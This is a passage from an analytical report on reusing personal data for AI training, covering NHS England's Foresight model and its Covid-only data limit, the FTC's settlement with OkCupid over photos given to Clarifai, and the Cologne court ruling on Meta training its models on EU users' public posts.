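The Foresight team joined an umbrella project instead of applying separately to NHS England for data. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research charity, had set up the project in 2020 through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre to study how existing health conditions affect Covid-19 and how Covid-19 affects them.

The June 2025 minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) list 21 earlier discussions of the umbrella by official advisers, from May 2020 to February 2024. Two of them were at a professional group whose members come from the BMA and the RCGP, but the second was in July 2021, more than two years before Foresight began. The BMA and the RCGP could therefore have known about the umbrella without hearing about the model.

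HDR UK's own Approvals and Oversight Board reviewed individual projects under the umbrella and could approve them, attach conditions or reject them. Foresight's register entry lists 3 December 2023 as the start date and 22 December as the date of both the latest approval and access to the data. The field for other approval committees is blank. medConfidential searched the minutes of the NHS advisory groups and found no mention of the model, even though the umbrella went back to one of those groups in February 2024. NHS England says that access followed "rigorous approval processes" and that members of the public helped to approve the research. Both this and the criticism can be true, because a board can be rigorous without being independent of the organisation that promotes the research.

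It is also unclear who was responsible for checking the purpose. The minutes name 16 universities, including UCL and King's, as data controllers and list HDR UK only as the applicant. medConfidential argues that HDR UK was in practice a controller. Its later article, *The Adolescent Health Study*, supports this with a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that the Foresight team published in August 2026. The preprint directs data requests to an HDR UK email address and credits a senior figure there with having "coordinated approvals".

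That evidence is weak, since an administrator might also answer enquiries and coordinate approvals. The board's rules are stronger evidence, because a body that can reject a project partly decides what the data are for, and the GDPR defines a controller by that decision. But according to medConfidential, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not. If so, NHS England had the legal duty to check Foresight's purpose but left the decision to another organisation's board.

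### Was it Covid research?

The researchers had a reasonable argument that training Foresight was Covid-19 research. The project's full title refers to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". According to the register entry, the model could identify vulnerable people for vaccination, answer "what if" questions about the pandemic and make quick predictions in the next pandemic. Covid-19 harmed people with many different conditions, both directly and by disrupting their care, so studying its effects requires records of more than infections.

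medConfidential says that the launch publicity in May 2025 barely mentioned the Covid limit and that officials added it after the complaints. This is only partly right. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), published on 8 May, already reported that the model was limited to Covid-19 research, and a footnote in the team's slides has the same restriction. But the launch release, which survives as NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, opens with the promise of a general change in patient care. The register entry also proposes virtual screening and simulated trials of medicines, neither of which has much to do with Covid-19.

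Eight other projects under the umbrella give the best indication of how an independent review would have gone. By June 2025 NHS England had ended HDR UK's power to approve projects, and it sent those still pending to its Advisory Group for Data, which had to decide whether each one fell within the Covid limit.

| Subject of the project | Group's advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, cancer and deaths among people with severe mental illness | Supported | Covid-19 might be a secondary aim, but the project was within scope |
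| Emergency visits for dental problems | Not supported | Covid-19 was not central enough |
| Health care use by people with atrial fibrillation | Supported | It had a Covid-19 purpose and could inform national policy |
| Stroke and dementia | Supported | Better risk models were within scope if they focused on Covid-19 |
| Statins and anticoagulants for stroke survivors | Not supported | Covid-19 was not central enough |
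| Simulated detection and management of aortic disease | Not supported | Covid-19 was an addition to a wider project |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported | It was within scope, but references to future research had to go |
| Hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life | Not supported | The purpose was too broad |

medConfidential told the ICO that the group had not supported the majority of the projects. The minutes show an even split. A majority of members opposed each of the four unsupported projects, which may be how the mistake arose. The broader criticism holds up all the same, because HDR UK's board had already approved all eight, and an independent group using the official limit accepted only half of them.

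Foresight as registered looks more like the projects that failed. A model of all diseases in all individuals is broader than a study of the last year of life, and Covid-19 is one of several applications, as it was in the aortic project. But the group accepted risk prediction for stroke and dementia, so a predictive model was not out of scope in itself. The preprint describes tests on direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. If the team had applied for those tests alone and committed to using the model for nothing else, the group might well have agreed.

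The commitment would be hard to enforce. A conventional study of Covid-19 and stroke produces findings on that subject, but Foresight can make predictions for any of its 40,000 codes, whatever its trainers intended, so a limit that applies only during training achieves little. The advisory group saw the same problem in the eight projects. It asked whether any of them would use AI, and told NHS England that the controller should know how people use a model's outputs after the project ends. The case study lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the Foresight team's next aims, which suggests the team knew it did not yet have permission for them.

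### De-identified records can still be personal data

NHS England and the researchers also relied on de-identification. The launch release said personal information had been "stripped away". The legal question is whether the records were anonymous or pseudonymised. Anonymous data no longer relate to anyone identifiable, so the GDPR, including its purpose limitation, does not apply to them. Pseudonymised data remain personal for anyone who can still trace the codes to people.

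medConfidential's example concerns a woman who has given birth three times. Before researchers see her record, NHS England replaces her name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code. It leaves the dates of her maternity events, and the same code connects them to everything else in her record. Anyone who knows her children's birthdays could therefore look for a patient with those three dates. Her friends and colleagues probably know them, as do other parents at the school.

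A rough calculation supports the claim that the dates of three births are almost certainly unique to one mother. Foresight's records cover about 1,880 days. If births are at least 300 days apart, three can fall within that period in about 355 million ways, more than ten for every woman and girl in England. Only a small fraction of those women had three babies in those years, so two of them would very rarely share all three dates. Mothers of two are harder to single out, because there are only about 1.3 million possible pairs of dates, but one more known event, such as the month of an operation, would usually be enough to do so. Anyone who identifies the mother can then read about any depression or miscarriage in her record.

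This does not mean that anyone did so. A researcher would have to be inside the secure environment, know the woman and be willing to break the rules. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the hardware and software, had no access to the records or the model. These controls make identification unlikely, but the data is still personal data. Michael Chapman, the NHS official in charge of the data, acknowledged that with rich health records it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could identify a person (DESIblitz).

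According to medConfidential, NHS England's position was that Foresight involved no personal data. An earlier ICO check gave this some support. It found that NHS Digital, the data body that later became part of NHS England, had followed the regulator's code of practice when anonymising hospital records, though the ICO added that the code was "only a guide" (HSJ's *NHS Digital is compliant with anonymisation code of practice, ICO says*). Under the ICO's newer guidance, pseudonymised data are still personal. The Court of Appeal has since ruled, in a case about a cyber-attack on the company DSG, that the test is whether the controller can identify the person, even if the attacker cannot (Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026)). If NHS England was the controller for Foresight, the ruling counts against its position, because it replaced the identifiers itself and holds the original records.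 American research rules are looser, since coded samples can fall outside them once the researcher agrees not to seek the key.

So purpose limitation applied, but it may not have been the strictest rule. The UK GDPR, like the EU's, favours further processing for scientific research, and a university project would qualify more easily than a company's commercial model. On that ground alone, the team might have defended a much wider purpose than Covid-19. The direction behind the GP collection had no such flexibility, and it applied whether or not the data were de-identified. The advisory group applied the Covid limit to all eight of the other projects in the same programme without asking whether their researchers could identify anyone. Ministers also needed a new direction to widen the permitted uses, even though Parliament had reformed purpose limitation in 2025.

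### The pause and its aftermath

The joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP wrote to NHS England in May 2025 questioning whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. By early June NHS England had agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. medConfidential objected that the officer was looking at too narrow a question and that NHS England was in effect investigating its own decisions. medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July.

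Little of what followed is public. In August NHS England updated its advisory group in a confidential session (NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025)). In September the ICO responded to a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, but withheld part of it (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)). Most of what is known about the ICO's conclusions comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. It says that the complaint lost its basis because the ICO did not regard HDR UK as a controller, and that the ICO relied on NHS England's acceptance of HDR UK's assurance that this was a Covid project. It also says the ICO found that NHS England's rules had not been followed. The ICO's reasoning matters to every other project in the environment, but the investigation report does not seem to be public, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

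In an earlier case with a more public outcome, the ICO announced in 2017, after a year-long investigation, that a 2015 agreement between UK hospitals and Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind had "failed to comply with data protection law" (The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*). By then the parties, including London's Royal Free hospital trust, had replaced the agreement. The ruling shows that a public health body's involvement does not make a data-sharing deal lawful. But it predates the GDPR and concerned an outside company's access to records, so it is a weak guide to cases where university researchers train a model inside the health service's own environment.

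The August 2026 preprint reopened the argument about what Foresight had achieved. In the passage medConfidential quotes, the team reports that before the pause it had trained several versions, including one on the full data set, and run initial tests, but had not yet asked to export the results through the process in which NHS staff check that outputs reveal nothing about individuals. medConfidential concludes that there is no evidence of success. More accurately, nobody outside the project can check whether there is any. This is a fairer criticism of the NHS England case study, which says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", than of the launch release, which mostly described what the model could do in future.

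Meanwhile the government has widened the use of the GP collection. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), issued in February, allow approved studies to receive the pandemic records of participants who have given explicit consent, with separate provisions for people who lack the capacity to decide. medConfidential says this tears up the Covid-only promise. Doctors' representatives had warned that reusing the data without asking patients could damage trust, while the health department insisted that explicit consent would be a condition (Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025)). The disagreement may be about timing, if people gave that consent when they joined a study years earlier. The Covid limit still applies to people who joined no such study.

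The new directions do not help Foresight, because it would need explicit consent from tens of millions of people. As of late 2026 the project is still on hold, and medConfidential says that HDR UK has not submitted it to the advisory group. An application limited to Covid-19 outcomes remains possible. The team could instead train a new model without the GP records, but it would probably need a new agreement for the hospital data too, because those data also came through the umbrella project and its Covid purpose.

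## Dating-profile photos used for face recognition: OkCupid and Clarifai

The Covid limit on English GP records came from a legal direction, but in the United States the nearest equivalent is often a promise in a company's own privacy policy. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the dating site OkCupid over one such promise, because it had given its users' photos to Clarifai, a company that makes face recognition software, in September 2014.

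### How the photos reached Clarifai

Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, was collecting data when he wrote to OkCupid co-founder Maxwell Krohn that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. One was president of Humor Rainbow, which operates OkCupid, and another ran Match Group, LLC, part of the group that had bought OkCupid in 2011.

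According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work in return. The two companies signed no agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data. OkCupid did not tell its users or give them a chance to opt out. The defendants neither admitted nor denied this account when they settled.

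Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, sometimes called a template. Training adjusts the model until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give clearly different ones. Dating profiles suit this training well because people post several clear photos of themselves under one account. Users' demographic details could also serve as labels for a model that estimates age or sex. Clarifai now offers software that identifies people in images and video and can analyse their age, race and gender, though it is unclear how much of that ability came from OkCupid's users.

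The New York Times reported the transfer in 2019. Before the article appeared, executives at Match and OkCupid prepared a statement denying any help to Clarifai. When users asked, OkCupid told them that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. The FTC opened an investigation and in 2020 sent Match a formal demand for documents, according to the National Law Review. Two years later, the FTC was still asking a federal court to enforce the demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Faces Probe Over Dating Photos’ Alleged Use in Database* (2022). Match argued that the agency had improper motives and asked for permission to investigate them. A magistrate judge refused, and also refused to seal the proceedings, according to *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (Mealey's, 2023). The FTC eventually won the dispute over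 documents, but it did not file its case until eleven and a half years after the transfer.

### Deception under Section 5

In its privacy policy, OkCupid promised not to share personal information "except as indicated in this Privacy Policy" or when it informed users and offered an opt-out. Clarifai was not among the recipients the policy listed.

- Service providers. Clarifai never did any work for OkCupid.
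- Business partners. The companies had no contract and no business relationship.
- Other businesses in the same family, such as Match. OkCupid's founders had put their own money into Clarifai, which did not make it an affiliate.
- Anyone with a legal right to the data, for example under a subpoena. Clarifai had only sent an email.
- Anyone else, if OkCupid first told users and let them opt out. It did neither.

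"Business partners" is the loosest of these categories. If OkCupid and Clarifai had signed a short agreement to develop image software together, OkCupid could have argued that Clarifai was a partner. Clarifai could then have trained the same models on the same photos, and the FTC would have had a much harder case.

To show deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency must show that a company made an express or implied claim to consumers that was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. The complaint has one deception count, which alleges that OkCupid said it would share data only with certain recipients and then shared it with another.

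The FTC's count depends on a false statement about sharing data, not on the use of the photos for face recognition. The FTC could have brought the same count if Clarifai had wanted the photos to illustrate a calendar. If OkCupid had instead trained its own face recognition model, it would not have shared the photos, so the FTC would have had to find a different false statement. Under the GDPR, both the calendar and OkCupid's own model would be new purposes, and OkCupid would have to explain how each was compatible with helping people find a partner.

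### If the policy had been vague

If OkCupid had reserved the right to share information with third parties to develop new technology, the FTC's count would have failed, because the company would have done roughly what it said it might do. The agency would still have had several weaker arguments.

Match and OkCupid market themselves on privacy, and the match.com homepage includes the line "Your privacy is crucial". A case could have relied on such general assurances, but it is far easier to prove that Clarifai was missing from a list of recipients than that a company did not really think privacy was crucial.

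The FTC could also have argued that OkCupid misled people by omission. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has said that the key concept for deepfakes is what a reasonable user would expect. If the FTC applied that standard here, OkCupid's users would have a decent argument, since few people who post a photo to get a date expect it to train face recognition software. A company's lawyers would reply that the policy disclosed this possibility.

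Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even when a company has broken no promise. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The injury is hard to prove here because one person's picture among three million changes the model very little, and she would struggle to show that she lost anything by it. The FTC did not make this argument against OkCupid. *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats that choice as a turn away from the previous leadership's broader use of unfairness.

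OkCupid's denials to its users were false, so they would have been deceptive whatever the policy said. But a case based only on the denials would have punished the cover-up, not the transfer itself.

State law can fill part of the gap. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face templates, and it lets people sue. One such suit against Clarifai over the OkCupid photos failed because the company had too little business in Illinois for a court there to have jurisdiction. The National Law Review reports that Clarifai had sold data to only two customers in the state, for a total of seven cents. Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user, brought a class action in Delaware alleging that Clarifai made a face template from her profile photo, according to Top Class Actions' *OkCupid user class action alleges Clarifai unlawfully collects, stores biometric data*.

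ArentFox Schiff advises companies to avoid phrases like "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until they next update the policy. That is sensible advice to a client, but it implies that, from a lawyer's point of view, OkCupid's mistake was being specific. Under the GDPR, companies have a reason to be specific, because a controller that describes its purposes vaguely has not "specified" them. American companies can also rewrite their terms after collecting the data, which raises separate problems.

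### What the settlement requires

The FTC filed the complaint and the settlement together on 30 March 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting the extent to which they collect, use, share, delete or protect personal information, their purposes in doing so, or what their privacy controls do. The order covers OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, but not the rest of Match's roughly 45 dating platforms, which include Tinder and Hinge.

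The order's ban on misstating purposes is its closest provision to purpose limitation, but OkCupid may still use its photos for something new as long as it describes the use honestly.

Published accounts disagree about the companies' other duties. McDermott's *FTC alleges dating app overshared with third parties* describes annual compliance reports for ten years. ArentFox Schiff gives ten years for the compliance obligations in one place and twenty years for the order's term in another. The FTC's press release calls the bans permanent. The text of the order is less demanding than McDermott's article and the press release indicate.

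| Duty | Duration |
|---|---|
| Make no misrepresentations about OkCupid's handling of personal information | 20 years, when the whole order expires |
| File a sworn compliance report | Once, a year after the court enters the order |
| Tell the FTC within 14 days about relevant changes in company structure or contacts | 10 years |
| Give the order to directors, and to managers responsible for privacy statements | 10 years |
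| Create records of revenue, privacy complaints and compliance | 10 years, keeping each record for 5 |
| Answer the FTC's written requests for further reports or documents within 14 days | As long as the order lasts |

The order takes legal force only when a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in April 2026.

*FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, points out that this order, unlike many earlier privacy orders, does not require the companies to set up and maintain a privacy programme. The companies also do not have to notify anyone. A user whose pictures went to Clarifai in 2014 may therefore never find out, which makes it hard for her to use any rights she has under state law.

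### Why there was no fine

The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It sued OkCupid under Section 13(b), which lets it ask a court for an injunction. Until 2021 the agency also used that section to recover money for consumers, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC now generally needs another provision to get money, such as a statute that carries its own penalties.

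In September 2025 Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle charges over misleading guarantees, locked accounts and a difficult cancellation process, according to the FTC's *Match Group, Inc*. In that case the agency also relied on section 19 of the FTC Act and on a statute about online subscriptions, as the FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* records. Six months later, the group's agreement over three million OkCupid photos required no payment.

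The age of the case probably also weakened the FTC's position in settlement negotiations, since what each side will accept depends on what it expects to get at trial. The FTC brings complaints when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to, and the transfer was over in 2014. The allegation that Match and OkCupid had been concealing it ever since helps make the violation look current, but a court might not have accepted that, and OkCupid's lawyers will have known it.

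Under the order, future violations could bring monetary penalties, according to MLex's *OkCupid settles with US FTC over claims it shares users’ data* (2026).

### Model deletion and its history

The settlement placed no obligations on Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing and which had made no promise to OkCupid's users. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not passed the data to anyone else. The public evidence that it deleted the models is weaker, because it consists of Clarifai's statement to Trahan's staff rather than a certification to the FTC. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

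Earlier settlements had legally required companies to delete data or algorithms. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy algorithms derived from them. The remedy became better known in January 2021 through the settlement with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*, Everalbum was alleged to have falsely told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they chose it, and to have misled them about whether deactivating their accounts would delete their photos. It had to delete photos from deactivated accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

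Digiday called deleting the trained algorithm a "novel remedy" and explained that an algorithm is a product of the data used to train it. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the algorithm it wanted them for. Deleting the whole model also avoids the technical problem of removing one person's data from it.

Other kinds of cases followed. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its diet app for children had collected without parents' permission. The case relied on the federal children's privacy statute, which also allows fines. In 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Samuel Levine (2025),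 who led consumer protection at the FTC in those years, told a Senate committee that the agency had "abandoned the fiction" that people could protect themselves by reading privacy policies. He listed the first ban on keeping children's data indefinitely to train AI models among the agency's results.

These orders all applied to companies that used the models themselves. OkCupid did not use Clarifai's models and could not delete them. The FTC could have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete them, as it made Rite Aid ask third parties, but OkCupid had never signed a contract that would have required Clarifai to comply. To force deletion, the FTC would probably have had to bring a case against Clarifai, most likely for unfairness.

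The FTC showed little interest in ordering deletion. On the day of the settlement, Meador told a conference that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, contrast this with the settlements under the former chair Lina Khan, when deletion was common. They also note that Disney did not have to delete any data in its $10 million settlement over children's privacy. The statute in Disney's case allowed fines, so the lack of a deletion order there looks like a policy choice. Meador added that all options remained available, and that the remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". By that standard, Clarifai's deletions in April did more for OkCupid's users than the order did.

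### Does a settlement like this deter anyone?

Critics thought the outcome was weak. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC director of public affairs, complained that the agency "doesn't order the company to delete the models trained on stolen data", in The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* (2026). Trahan called Clarifai's later deletions a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman, Joe Simonson, dismissed the matter as "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats". Meador gave a more substantial defence, describing the settlement as law enforcement rather than regulation in advance and saying the agency was not there to tell everyone how to run their business.

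The limits on the FTC's powers are a good reason for the missing fine, so that complaint is really about Congress. They are a weaker answer to the other complaints. The agency had obtained privacy programmes in many earlier settlements, and it could at least have pressed OkCupid to tell its users what had happened. OkCupid might have refused because the case was old, but a notice would have cost far less than a trial.

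The delay probably weakened deterrence more than the lack of a fine did. Face recognition has improved enormously since 2014, so a model that Clarifai trained then was probably worth little by April 2026, and deleting it would have been a much smaller loss than in 2015. A deletion order would have had to come within a few years of the transfer to be a serious penalty. The FTC did not start investigating until a newspaper reported the transfer nearly five years later, and it then spent years in court trying to get the documents.

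## Social media posts used for AI training in Europe: Meta

Unlike the FTC in its case against OkCupid, European regulators do not need a broken promise to act, and since 2024 they have had a much larger change of use to consider. On 27 May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training its AI models on the public posts of adult users in the EU, including posts written a decade before chatbots became popular. The debate since then has been mostly about whether Meta has a legal basis and much less about whether AI training is compatible with the original purpose, although the GDPR requires both.

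### The plan, the pause and the restart

Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so its lead regulator in the EU is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Meta told the DPC about its plan in March 2024 and its users in June, with training due to start on 26 June. The email to users said the company was "preparing to expand AI at Meta to your region", according to heise online's *AI training with user data*. noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should ask users' permission first. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) describes an objection option so well hidden that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. Meta then said it would train only on public content and leave out posts by minors, but within days it postponed the training at the DPC's request.

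In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, so that regulators across the EU would take a common approach. The issue had also arisen with X. *GDPR & AI*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, traces the request to court proceedings that the DPC had brought against X over the training of its model. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion explains when a model counts as anonymous, how a developer can justify relying on legitimate interests, and what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

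Meta took a revised plan to the DPC, which collected comments from other regulators and recommended more safeguards. Meta improved its objection form and agreed to remove some identifying details from the data. On 14 April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May, using adults' public posts, comments, photos and videos, along with their conversations with Meta's AI. The Hamburg data protection authority warned users that the training data included "all data from the past" and that Meta would also use the data outside its own networks, for example to train its Llama language model.

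noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May. Its founder, Max Schrems, pointed out that more than 400 million European users could each claim about €500 in damages, according to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025). That would come to some €200 billion. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia went to court instead, applying to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction. The night before the hearing, the DPC published a statement that welcomed Meta's improvements. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later.

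### Why Meta did not ask for consent

Meta relies on legitimate interests rather than consent, so it can use everyone's posts except those of people who object. Because most users never change a default, this probably gives Meta nearly all of the posts, whereas asking users to opt in would have given it only a small fraction.

Consent has a second drawback for Meta, because a user can consent only for herself. Her posts also mention and show other people, some of whom have no account. Meta could not realistically find and ask them all, but legitimate interests can cover people it has never contacted.

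Performance of a contract would have been a weak legal basis for Meta's training. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that Italy's regulator rejected it for OpenAI's training on ChatGPT conversations. A court in Rome annulled the resulting €15 million fine in March 2026. The French regulator regards legitimate interests as usually the most suitable basis when developers reuse open data or scrape the web, and the Board's opinion accepts that basis for training in general.

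A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, which the EU's Court of Justice has set out in a series of judgments.

1. The company, or a third party, must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real. A commercial interest can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, which means that no less intrusive method would work equally well.
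3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interests, though the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Honouring the objections people submit through its form helps Meta at the third step, the balancing test, because people who feel strongly can opt out.

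### How the Cologne court applied the test

Meta easily met the first step. It wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions, help plan a holiday, draft text and produce images, all adapted to regional customs. The court found this interest concrete and present because Meta intended to start within days.

Whether Meta needed the data was a harder question. The consumer association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, and that it had to show that each item of data was necessary. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It reasoned that demands no developer could meet would contradict the Board's acceptance of legitimate interests as a legal basis for training. Meta had the burden of proof, but in emergency proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely true than not.

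Schrems had offered a more practical alternative in The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, where he says that consent from 10% of users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning European languages and idioms. Ten per cent would be about 40 million people, which seems enough for German grammar. It might be too few for Maltese or regional dialects, and people who volunteer may write differently from others. Meta has an interest in more data even where less would be enough, so a full trial would need evidence on how much worse a model trained on volunteers' posts would be.

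At the third step, the court first considered the consequences for users. It reasoned that training would rarely expose anyone to new social or professional harm, because the posts were already public and search engines could find them. It also reasoned that a model is not an archive. But it acknowledged that a model may memorise personal data and that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of later training runs so that the information would fade.

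The court then asked what users could reasonably have expected, and its answer depended on when they posted. It found that anyone who posted after 26 June 2024 should have expected training, because Meta had announced it on 10 June. This is a little harsh on people who read a few days later that Meta had postponed the plan. The court found that users could not reasonably have expected training on older posts, because it goes far beyond the general product improvement they might have anticipated.

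Meta won on the older posts anyway, because users had about six weeks before training began to object or make their posts private. The court also gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in its AI Act, of becoming a leader in trustworthy AI. Relying on users to object puts much of the burden on them, and those who have died or forgotten an old account will not do so. The court conceded that people who appear in other users' posts cannot prevent the training, and that schools, clubs and other institutions cannot object on behalf of people on their pages. It allowed the use of these people's data because it judged the intrusion slight.

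The part of the ruling on sensitive data is the most open to challenge. The court accepted that Meta's dataset was bound to contain some, such as remarks about people's health. Article 9 makes an exception for data that people have deliberately made public, which covers what users wrote about themselves but not what they wrote about others. For data about others, the court held that Article 9's ban on processing applies only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data, an idea it took from a Court of Justice judgment about search engines. The UK regulator, the ICO (2024), had warned developers against this analogy some months earlier. A search engine points to existing pages and can delist a result on request, whereas a generative model produces something new and its developer has no comparable way to remove a person. The Cologne court said the point might have to go to the Court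 of Justice in full proceedings.

Opinions of the ruling differ sharply. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls it convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025), another firm, considers it important guidance for any company that wants to train on customer data. Pesch thinks the court gave too much weight to the DPC's one-page statement, which cites no provision of the GDPR, and to written assurances from a Meta product manager. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, say those assurances did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. Pesch also reports that the Hamburg regulator told the court he would start an urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position.

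### The step that everyone left out

The Board's opinion does not cover Article 6(4), on the compatibility of purposes. It notes that the provision may be relevant to developing and deploying models, but leaves national authorities to assess whether it applies.

The DPC, the national authority that mattered most, published no reasoning on the point with its statement. In Cologne, Meta did not rely on Article 6(4), and the court observed that the provision is not a legal basis anyway. The court mentioned purpose limitation only as one of several further duties that were not the focus of the association's challenge. The best-known European ruling on training with old posts therefore barely addresses the rule that deals most directly with using old data for new purposes.

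The court might have reached a different result under the compatibility test than under the balancing test. Both depend partly on people's expectations and the safeguards, but the balancing test also includes the value of the new use to the company, and the court relied heavily on Meta's interest in training and on Europe's ambitions in AI. None of the five factors in Article 6(4) covers the company's interest in the new use. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add that factor, but doing so would weaken a rule meant to hold companies to their original purposes.

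### A post from 2012

Suppose a woman in Cologne posted a public photograph of herself and her brother on Facebook in 2012, with a caption thanking him for caring for her after a knee operation. Facebook collected the post to show it to other people. In 2025, Meta uses it to train Llama.

Meta's best argument that the purposes are linked is that it has always used posts to improve its services, and that an assistant inside Facebook that understands how Germans write is another improvement. This argument has some force for an assistant that only Facebook users see, but much less for Llama, which outside developers can download and build into products unrelated to Facebook. At the hearing, the Hamburg regulator drew the same distinction between AI that only improves an existing service and a model that anyone can use separately. The Court of Justice requires a concrete and sufficiently close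 link, and it is hard to find one between a caption written for friends and a customer-service bot built by an outside developer.

The context of collection favours the woman, although Meta can reply that she chose the "public" setting and so accepted that strangers, search engines and companies might read the post. Few people in 2012 knew that language models existed, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The Cologne court also noted that Meta's terms prohibit the scraping of accounts, which gave users a reason to think that nobody would harvest their posts in bulk. According to the ICO, when someone provided data years earlier for another purpose, their expectations were "by default, different". Meta told her about the plan in notices in 2024 and 2025, but these could not change what she had reason to expect when she posted.

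Most public posts are trivial, and Meta could say that this woman published her own medical news. But her brother published nothing. If she had thanked him for coming while he was having chemotherapy, the post would contain his health data, and he would have had no say in it. The Court of Justice has held that, unless an exception applies, the Article 9 ban covers a dataset collected as a whole if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest. Meta cannot sort billions of posts reliably enough to be sure that no such item is left.

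The consequences for her are likely to be small, because one caption among billions will hardly affect the model, and a model is unlikely to repeat text that appears only once in its training data. The case against Meta depends on rare but lasting harm. Pesch points out that researchers have extracted personal contact details from trained models, and that a model may also produce false statements about a real person, which could hurt more than the original post. If the woman suffers such harm, Meta cannot recall the copies of Llama that other companies have downloaded.

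Safeguards are the strongest factor in Meta's favor. It removed some identifying information, told users by email and in its apps, and let them object or hide their old posts with a single setting. In the Cologne case, however, nobody disputed that the data remained personal after Meta had processed it. An objection stops future training but does not undo past training, and the brother can't object to the use of a photograph on his sister's account.

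Because the factors have no fixed weights, a regulator could decide either way on an assistant inside Facebook. For Llama, the weak link between the purposes and the woman's expectations in 2012 should outweigh the safeguards, so training on the post was probably incompatible. Meta would then have needed her consent, or a specific law, for the older posts. It could have made a much better case for posts made after June 2024, when it had already announced training as a purpose. Meta could still have trained on European posts, but it would have lost the use of most of its archive for training.

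### Disputes since the Cologne ruling

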